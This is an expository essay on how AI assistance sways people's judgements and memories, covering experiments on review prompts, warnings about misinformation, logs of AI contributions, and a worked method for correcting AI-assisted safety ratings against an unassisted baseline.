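Some interfaces show people the AI's work immediately but make them answer a question about it before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two such questions in an experiment with 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, and the error carried over into the draft.

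One group had to choose a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed. A second had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the planted errors.

People asked about assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people asked what would happen if a step failed accepted it most often. No other difference in acceptance was significant. Neither question reliably reduced acceptance compared with the "Proceed" button, so the experiment gives little support for adding a question and suggests that a badly chosen one doesn't help. Participants rated the two questions together as more helpful than either alone, but the combination didn't measurably reduce their acceptance of flawed work.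 Ghosh and colleagues note that in Buçinca's experiment, too, people disliked the designs that worked best.

A further analysis in the paper's appendix, which adjusts for differences between participants, reverses two of the main results. The assumptions group is now less accurate than those who clicked "Proceed" (33% compared with 52%), and flawed plans now appear easier to judge than sound ones. Yet the paper describes the group figures as consistent with its main results. The analysis may have counted wrong answers as right ones. If so, it would favour the question about assumptions, but no one can rely on either reading until the paper is corrected.

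The same model, GPT-4o, wrote the plans, the drafts and the list of possible assumptions that participants chose from. Participants could also type their own, but the list drew their attention to the model's suggestions. A model that doesn't detect a faulty assumption is unlikely to list it. A fixed question written by a person would avoid this problem for a rater checking an AI's answer.

These interfaces are meant to help people catch errors, which would make their approval stronger evidence. They can't make people's reports independent, because everyone still starts from the same draft.

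### Warnings after the event

If someone has already seen false information, an investigator can warn her before she gives her account. Warnings may prompt people to think harder about where a detail came from, and can also correct the belief that the later source was accurate. In 2014 Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay combined the results of many experiments and found that warnings generally reduce the misinformation effect. Telling participants what the experiment was really about, and that it had included false details, worked especially well.

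A general warning did much less in an experiment reported in *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026). Participants imagined being an undercover agent and watched four videos of similar surveillance missions. They then watched another agent's account of the first mission. The account contained four false details, two from the other missions and two entirely new. Just before the memory tests, about half the participants read a warning that people's reports can include mistakes, with an instruction to rely on their own memory of the first mission.

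On a multiple-choice test, the warning reduced the average number of new false details that people accepted from 0.49 to 0.31 out of two, about a third of a standard deviation. It had no significant effect on details borrowed from the other missions, which people had seen, though not in the first video. It also had no significant effect when people recalled the mission in their own words or answered open questions. Few people reported the false details on those tests, so there was less for a warning to prevent. The warning did not increase the number of correct answers on any test.

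The weak result for borrowed details matters for incident reports because the same kind of failure often recurs. Suppose an engineer has seen a program delete files several times, and an AI summary of Tuesday's failure includes a real detail from the week before. The detail will seem familiar because she did see it, and a general warning may not help her put it in the right week.

Warnings can also make people reject true details that a later source mentioned. Smołka and Rubínová found no such loss in their main analysis, but found some sign of it on the multiple-choice test in an alternative analysis. In the autocomplete experiments, telling writers about an assistant's slant did not reduce its effect on their opinions, so warnings that protect memories may not protect judgements. Looking for specific errors seems more promising, as it was for readers of AI-written police reports. An investigator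 could tell the witness, "The chatbot added the colour of the light", but only with a record of what the chatbot added.

### Logs of prompts and drafts

A writing program can keep that record automatically. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a tool that stores a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions as she works. She can then declare her AI use without having to remember which ideas were hers and which were the AI's. People in their experiment often got this wrong after a week. They point out that when two people write together, each can remember or take notes on what the other contributed, but a writer working with an AI has no partner who can do this.

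A developer can use a log to see which ratings followed a recommendation, but a log can't stop a suggestion from changing someone's memory or opinion. To find out how much logs improve people's declarations of what an assistant contributed, researchers could let half of them consult the log before answering and compare both groups' answers with the full record.

A log misses anything a witness retypes from a chatbot on her phone. It also contains private thoughts and abandoned drafts, and people may avoid a logged tool if they expect an opposing lawyer or an employer to read the log. For ratings, a developer could reduce the privacy problem by recording only which suggestions appeared on the screen, when, and what the rater chose before and after.

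### Correcting ratings with an unassisted baseline

An investigator with two statements about a collision has too few reports for statistics to help much, but a developer often has thousands of ratings. She can take a random sample of the items, have other raters judge them without the AI's verdict, and use the differences to correct the average for the full set. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method of this kind in 2023 called prediction-powered inference. They used it to combine a large set of machine predictions with a small set of trusted measurements. Here the assisted ratings take the place of the predictions, and the unassisted ratings take the place of the measurements:

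corrected average = average of all assisted ratings + average of (unassisted − assisted) in the sample.

Suppose 1,000 raters each see a reply with the model's verdict on whether it breaks a safety rule, and 790 agree with the verdict. The developer picks 100 of these replies at random and gives each to a new rater who doesn't see the verdict. The table compares the two ratings of those 100 replies.

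| | Unassisted rater agrees with the model | Unassisted rater disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted rater agrees with the model | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| Assisted rater disagrees | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

In the sample, agreement is 10 points lower among unassisted raters, so the corrected estimate is 79 − 10 = 69%, with a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. Without the correction, the 1,000 assisted ratings would have given 79% with a margin of only 2.5 points, but that estimate is probably too high. The 100 unassisted ratings alone would have given 70% with a margin of 9 points.

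The correction therefore gives about the same precision as 150 unassisted ratings, so the 1,000 assisted ratings add only as much information about unaided opinion as 50 more unassisted ones would. They add more when the two kinds of rating match more closely. If every assisted rater copied the model, agreement in the full set would be 100%, the correction would bring it back down to the unassisted 70%, and the assisted ratings would add nothing.

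The method corrects an average but doesn't identify which individual ratings the assistant changed. A developer who trains a reward model on the original 1,000 ratings would still train it on the assistant's influence, unless she built a similar correction into the training. An overall correction can also hide differences between topics. If the assistant sways raters much more on medical questions than on cookery, she needs a separate sample for each topic, and 100 ratings split evenly over ten topics would give her only ten for each.

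The baseline measures how far the assistant moved people, but not whether it moved them towards the truth. If an assistant makes raters more accurate, as quotations did in DeepMind's experiment, correcting their ratings towards unaided opinion removes that improvement.

### The cost of staying unassisted

The 100 extra ratings in the example add 10% to the number the developer has to collect. Each may also take longer than an assisted one if assistance saves time, though assistance didn't save time in the experiment with quotes about vaccines. Halving the 7-point margin would take about 500 unassisted ratings.

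It may be harder to ensure that the baseline raters work alone. If one in ten secretly copied the model's verdict, their agreement with the model would rise from 70% to 73%, and the corrected estimate would rise by the same three points. The field studies suggest that the platform matters a great deal, since signs of AI use were far more common on Mechanical Turk than on Prolific. A developer could have raters work in a supervised room on computers without internet access, but this costs more and limits who can take part.

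Recruiting only people who never use AI would create a different problem, because they probably differ from other raters in age, occupation and attitude to technology. It is better to recruit one group of raters and randomly choose which of them will see the verdict. The two resulting groups should then differ only by chance, apart from whether they see the verdict. Ratings from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are largely free of chatbot influence, but they concern older systems, so they can't show what people think of a new model's answers.

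Even a rater who follows the rules may have spent years reading AI-written text and come to prefer its style. Comparing randomly assigned groups can't reveal this influence, because it affects both groups equally. The baseline shows what people think without the assistant's verdict on a particular item, which may differ from what they would think if they had never used an assistant.
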